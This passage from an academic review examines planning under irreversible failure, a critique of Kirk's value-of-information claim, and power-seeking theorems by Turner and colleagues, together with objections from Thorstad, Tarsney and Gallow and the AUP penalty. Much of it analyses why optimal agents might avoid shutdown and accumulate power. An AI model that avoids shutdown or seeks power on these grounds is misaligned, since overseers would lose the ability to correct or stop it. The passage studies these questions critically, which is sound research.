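In the experiments, the agents planned with a learned model that predicts what the camera will show next. The full method sampled several possible futures, estimated how long each would take to reach the goal, and allowed the plan to branch. On four tasks with sudden irreversible failures, it succeeded 91.4% of the time on average. Removing the branching lowered success by only 1 to 4 percentage points on each task, while planning with a single predicted future lowered it by 17.5 to 26.5. On those tasks the agent had to account for the risk of falling,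 but it got no warning that would have let it react.

On the locked-door task, branching raised the success rate from 59% to 87% when the planner had the true simulator and the true time to the goal. With learned versions of both, the full method reached only 71%. The value of being able to react therefore also depends on how well the agent predicts what it will see.

### Can irreversible failure make information harmful?

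In the cases discussed so far, the value of information is never negative. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (Kirk, January 2026) argues that it can be negative when failure is permanent, as in bank runs, defaults and revolts, where bad news leads people to do something that destroys the system.

In Kirk's model, several players share a belief about a hidden state. They continue, and the system survives, while that belief is above some threshold. Below it, at least one player withdraws, and the system may collapse for good. Kirk argues that this makes the probability of survival a concave function of the shared belief near the threshold. More precise information spreads beliefs out, which lowers the average of a concave function, so on this argument the players should choose to be less well informed. Kirk calls an equilibrium safe if the chance of collapse within any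 fixed time shrinks to zero as the noise in the signals does, and the argument implies that no safe equilibrium can exist under full transparency.

The argument assumes that everyone has the same belief, that all information comes through one public channel, and that nobody can privately learn more. It also holds the players' strategies fixed while the information changes.

Even with these assumptions, the claim about concavity is wrong. Suppose the players withdraw, causing certain collapse, whenever they think the chance of a good state is below one half. If they start at 60% and learn nothing, the system always survives. If they learn the state, it survives only 60% of the time, so information lowers survival. But if they start at 40%, the system always collapses without information and survives 40% of the time with it. The probability of survival is a step function of the players' belief,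 which is not concave, so whether information helps depends on which side of the threshold they start. Kirk's formal proof has a related error. The slope of its survival function increases at the threshold, which makes the function convex there.

Kirk's worked example doesn't establish the claim either. Two lenders see private signals equal to 1 plus noise when the state is good, and each withdraws if its signal is below a cutoff that is less than 1. Kirk concludes that collapse remains likely as the noise vanishes. But with a cutoff of 0.5, the chance that at least one lender withdraws in the good state falls from 29% when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 to less than one in a million when it is 0.1. In the version Kirk uses to prove his transparency theorem, a lender never does worse by continuing than by withdrawing, so "always continue" is an equilibrium however precise the signals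 are, and it never leads to collapse.

Kirk's last example has a single decision maker, a colonial power whose taxes might provoke a revolt. The colonial power can ignore a report, so more information can't lower its best expected payoff unless it is tempted to act against its own plans. More information may lower the chance that its rule survives, but only if it decides that the extra revenue is worth the risk.

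A weaker claim does hold, which is that public information can hurt a group whose members can't trust one another to ignore it. Suppose two lenders fund a firm that is sound with probability 0.6 and weak otherwise. If either withdraws, the firm closes for good. Their payoffs are:

| Lenders' choices | Sound firm | Weak firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 10 each | −1 each |
| One withdraws | 0 for that lender, −8 for the other | 0 for that lender, −8 for the other |
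| Both withdraw | −6 each | −6 each |

Assume that both stay whenever neither would gain by withdrawing alone. Without news, they stay and expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6 each. Now suppose a public report will reveal whether the firm is weak. If it is, each does better by withdrawing, whatever the other does, so both withdraw. Before the report, each therefore expects only 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 6 = 3.6, so both would vote against publishing it.

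Kirk attributes the harm to irreversible failure rather than coordination problems, but here the closure is harmful because each lender has a reason to leave first. A single lender who held both loans would read the same report, keep the money in the firm and lose nothing by knowing. The agreement to stay uninformed is also fragile. While the other lender stays, a lender who looks privately at the accounts can avoid a loss of 1 in the 40% of cases where the firm is weak. Each would therefore pay up to 0.4 to look, so Kirk has to assume that nobody can.

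## Whether optimal policies keep options open without being told to

So far, whether to wait, commit or look first has depended on particular payoffs. Turner and colleagues asked what optimal policies have in common across all possible payoffs. They defined POWER as an average of the best attainable value over many reward functions, and proved that in certain environments, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. If this holds in many environments, designers don't need to reward flexibility, but they may find it hard to build an agent that accepts shutdown, because shutdown removes its options.

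### Moving the same rewards to different states

Suppose the delivery robot can leave its depot by either of two corridors and can't turn back. The left corridor leads to one room, L. The right corridor leads to two rooms, A and B. The robot stays for ever in the room it enters. The rooms pay 10, 5 and 0 per step, and nothing else pays anything. There are six ways to assign these rewards:

| L | A | B | Best corridor |
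|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

These are permutations of a single reward function, so they give the same rewards to different states. In the theorems, going right is optimal for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations make right strictly better as make left strictly better. The full definition also includes permutations that move rewards into the corridors and the depot. With these included and γ = 0.9, right is best in 19 of 30 cases and left in 11.

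The proof takes any reward function that makes left strictly better and swaps the rewards of the two corridors, and those of rooms L and A. Going right is now worth at least what going left was worth before, because the robot can go to A. Going left is now worth what going to A was worth before, which was less, so right is strictly better. Swapping again restores the original rewards, so each reward function that makes left strictly better is matched with a different one that makes right strictly better. Left therefore cannot be strictly better for a majority of reward functions.

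The general proposition compares two actions by the patterns of discounted state visits that can follow them. Suppose that swapping some pairs of states turns every pattern available after action a′ into one available after action a. If the agent can reach the states beyond these actions only by taking one of them, or an equivalent action, then a is optimal for at least as many permutations as a′. If the agent also can't return to its starting state after a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions of reward functions.

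The earlier hub example, with one end state on the left and three behind a hub on the right, doesn't meet this condition when γ is below 1, because the agent reaches the left end state one step sooner. Turner and colleagues have a separate theorem for agents that maximise long-run average reward, which depends only on where the agent ends up. The theorem covers the hub example, and also shutdown if the model represents it as a single state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could instead settle in at least two other states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who avoids the nearest ghost can still reach thousands of end states, so staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, though few of them resemble the game's score.

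Moving to a state with more POWER can be suboptimal for most reward functions. A counterexample like the one in the paper has three rooms in a row. A robot can enter room 1 and later move on to room 2 and then room 3, or it can go straight to room 2. It can stay in any room but can never go back. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, POWER is about 3/4 in room 1 and 2/3 in room 2. But room 1 has the highest reward only a third of the time. In the other cases, going straight to room 2 is optimal because entering room 1 first delays the robot's arrival at the best room.

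### From optimal agents to other decision rules

Few real agents are optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that the swapping argument doesn't need optimality. They consider any decision rule with an adjustable parameter, such as a utility function. The rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if a single permutation turns every parameter setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second.

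Suppose Pac-Man can end the game by dying, eating a cherry or eating an apple. An agent that picks the outcome with the highest utility is retargetable from death to fruit, because if it picks death, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes it pick the cherry instead. The same swap works for an agent that always picks the outcome with the lowest utility. An agent that picks at random picks fruit twice as often as death. An agent that always picks death, whatever the utilities, is not retargetable.

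If a rule is retargetable from death to fruit, at least as many settings favour fruit as favour death. If n different permutations each retarget the rule in this way, and no two of them ever produce the same setting, at least n times as many settings favour fruit as favour death. Here two permutations work, one for each fruit, which gives the same four-to-two majority as in the robot's table.

However, the larger set of alternatives isn't always the one that keeps options open. At the start of the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player can climb down a ladder or take one of four other actions. If each action has its own reward and the agent picks the highest, at least four times as many reward functions favour the other actions as favour the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same ratio for a simple learning algorithm that tries the actions and then takes the one with the highest estimated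 reward. Whether most reward functions keep options open depends on what the rewards can distinguish. If every action except the ladder is fatal, most ways of rewarding actions lead to death, but most ways of rewarding later outcomes lead down the ladder.

### Drawing the states differently

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) turns this dependence into an objection. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

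Suppose the robot switches itself off in room L. If the three rooms have independent uniform rewards, the robot goes left a third of the time. If we instead model the same building so that the left corridor leads to 98 separate sleeping states, each with its own reward, the robot goes left 98% of the time.

Thorstad argues that either response to Dreamland raises a problem. One can accept that most agents would enter it, but then designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or one can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the sleeping states are much alike and value them similarly. That is more plausible, and it brings the robot back to one third if all 98 states have the same reward. But then counting states is not enough, because one also has to decide how agents are likely to value them. If that is true of Dreamland, it is also true of the many states outside shutdown.

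The count isn't a neutral starting point, but part of the case for avoiding shutdown doesn't depend on it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses decision trees to compare the lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. In the simplest comparison, one position gives more power than another if it allows every lottery the other allows and at least one more. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left. If it could have produced the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival gives it more power, however finely a modeller divides the outcomes.

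Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely than not to choose the position with more power. "Randomly generated" here means that swapping outcomes doesn't change the probabilities, that no range of utilities has zero probability, and that the agent is almost never indifferent between all outcomes. The agent tosses a coin if two positions are equally good.

This argument doesn't apply to Dreamland, since the agent can't count those sheep anywhere else. It is also an idealisation for shutdown, because people may treat an idle machine differently from one that is off, which could lead to different outcomes.

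### When the symmetry is only approximate

The swap in the robot example works because each route leads to one room with certainty. If steering were unreliable on the right, the robot might enter the room it chose 90% of the time and the other room 10% of the time. No swap of states would then turn the left route into one of the routes on the right, so the proposition would not apply.

With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, going right is still optimal in four of the six permutations. Raising the 5 to 9.5 makes going left optimal in four of the six. A robot that aims for a room worth 10 expects only 9 if the other room on the right is worth nothing, so it prefers a certain 9.5 on the left.

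Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can break the symmetry, and they leave "almost similar" sets of outcomes to later work. They point out that many simulated environments are regular enough for their average-reward theorem, such as a building with several similar rooms that a robot can move between reliably. They also expect their main conclusions to generalise, and the robot example gives this some support. If the three rooms have independent uniform rewards, unreliable steering lowers the chance that going right is best only from 66.7% to 63.3%. A small departure from symmetry makes little difference on average in this example, although the claim no longer holds for every reward function.

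### Whether agents' goals resemble permuted rewards

The most important objection for predicting behaviour is that counting permutations may not help predict what any actual agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of an agent that values shutdown at 3, two states in a left-hand room at 2, two states in a right-hand room at 1, and everything else at 0. This agent shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s would send it to the right-hand room, but that doesn't change what the agent does with the values it actually has.

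The count might instead measure how easily the agent could have had other values. Thorstad replies that this depends on how agents acquire values, which the theorem doesn't model. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most permutations of a decent person's values favour one of the crimes, but this doesn't mean a decent person is lucky not to be a criminal. An agent with some capacity to learn values, whose trainers try to teach it good ones, isn't equally likely to end up with every permutation.

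Suppose a designer wants the delivery robot to go left and gives it the right reward function 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, a mistake assigns the rewards to the three rooms at random. Overall, the robot goes right in 0.1 × 2/3, or about 7%, of cases. The two-thirds comes from counting permutations, but the 10% has to be estimated from evidence about designers and training.

Turner and colleagues concede much of this. They note that some permutations may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful ways of gaining power. Turner and Tadepalli defend a closer link to trained agents, arguing that training with different rewards would produce agents with different goals. In a passage Thorstad quotes, they speculate that advanced reinforcement learning would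 therefore produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward function. Thorstad answers that this goes well beyond what they have proved. Even if true, it would leave open which settings designers are likely to choose.

For an agent with one known reward function, the theorems add nothing to solving the MDP. They show that most permutations of a reward function favour keeping options open, but the function itself may be an exception. If the robot's reward is 10 in room L and less elsewhere, it goes left, even if most other reward functions favour a different choice.

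Keeping options open is also very different from taking control of anything. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove when seeking POWER takes it away from anyone else. In Tarsney's example, everyone in a group ordering pizza would defer to anyone else's choice of toppings, so each person has complete power over the order without taking it from the others. Power leads to conflict when people want different things and won't give way.

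### Random goals in other kinds of decision

Philosophers have since asked how much we can infer about an agent's choices if we know nothing about its goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assigns each possible world a random value. The values are independent, have the same expected value, and are distributed symmetrically around it. In a one-off decision, an agent with these values is as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse, however the acts' consequences differ.

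Later choices break this tie. Suppose there are ten prizes, one offered each day, and the agent can either take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If it cares only about which prize it gets, it takes the first prize only if that is the best of the ten. With random goals, it waits on the first day with probability 90%. Gallow concludes that random goals favour acts that allow more choices later. They also favour acts that leave less to chance and, in many simple cases, acts that preserve the agent's current desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

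An agent can prefer more choices without preferring survival. In Gallow's example, an agent can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and choose again if it lives. In a simpler version, the safe act gives one prize, while an agent that survives a single round of roulette chooses among three others. If every outcome, including death, has an independent uniform value between 0 and 1, roulette is worth 1/6 × 1/2 + 5/6 × 3/4 ≈ 0.71 on average, so the agent plays about 71% of the time. It accepts the risk because, when goals are random, death is on average no worse than any other outcome.

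Gallow applies the same caution to the fear that an agent would eliminate people to keep its options open. People might threaten its future choices, but they also create many of them, since dealing with other agents requires more decisions.

Tarsney reaches a more favourable verdict on the claim that agents seek power, but he also proves a limit on it. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The better position depends on the agent's goals:

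| Agent's goals | Expected utility if it rules one out | Expected utility if it favours one |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Therefore, no ranking of all positions by power can predict which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose. The robot with unreliable steering behaved similarly. It chose to make sure it avoided the bad room when the other two were about equally good, but accepted some risk to reach the good room when there was only one.

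Offering more options isn't always enough to make an action strictly more likely to be optimal either. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first lower one, so going down offers a copy of the upper lottery plus another option. But the agent goes up whenever it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down whenever it prefers outcome 2, so an agent with random preferences is equally likely to do either.

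The prediction is stronger for an agent that has a good chance of gaining nearly complete control over what happens. An agent with almost any goal would find such control attractive, unless it already expects a very good outcome or would have to sacrifice a lot to gain control. Tarsney thinks the prediction may be of little use in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from having complete control and seeking power requires large sacrifices.

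### Penalising changes in what an agent can do

Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break a vase while crossing a room, because breaking it would reduce the agent's options. This is a tendency across reward functions, so it doesn't protect against a mistake in the particular one a designer gives a robot. If the designer rewards the robot only for reaching the far side, and the vase stands on the shortest path, the robot should break it.

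Attainable utility preservation (AUP) adds the missing incentive. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes an agent that earns reward for its task and pays a penalty for changing its ability to achieve a range of auxiliary goals. Apart from scaling, it maximises

r(s, a) − λ · Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the best value the agent could still achieve for auxiliary goal i after taking action a, ∅ is doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

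Suppose the path through the vase is worth 9 and the path around it is worth 8. Breaking the vase lowers the attainable value of one auxiliary goal from 5 to 2 and leaves the others unchanged. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is 1.5, so the path through the vase is worth 7.5 and the robot goes around.

The formula uses absolute values, so it also penalizes the agent for becoming more capable. If picking up a master key would save the robot half a point on its task but raise the attainable value of three auxiliary goals by 1 each, the penalty is again 1.5 and the robot leaves the key. Unlike AUP, empowerment and a flexibility bonus would both favour taking the key.

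The early tests, published in 2020, used small grid worlds. Turner reports that the agents avoided irreversible side effects and still did their tasks, even when their auxiliary goals were randomly generated and carried no information about what the designer wanted. He and his colleagues then tested AUP in SafeLife, a more complex set of environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. According to his dissertation, AUP worked there with little overhead and no loss of performance on the intended task.

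Random auxiliary goals have a drawback similar to the one Dreamland exposed. On average they give a pebble the same weight as a vase, so they protect both equally unless the designer adds information about which matters.

Turner's later work on delayed specification takes that information into account. It describes a game in which an agent starts out not knowing its real goal and a person reveals it later. To solve the game, the agent maximises its expected performance over the plausible goals, weighted by their probabilities. This is the learning planner's problem from the valley, with the person's goal in place of the value of the species. An agent that could solve it exactly would spare the vase whenever the chance that someone wants it justifies the longer path, and would need no separate penalty. AUP is a rough substitute for this calculation when an agent can't list the goals or their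 probabilities, and Turner does not present it as a reliable way to stop agents from seeking power.
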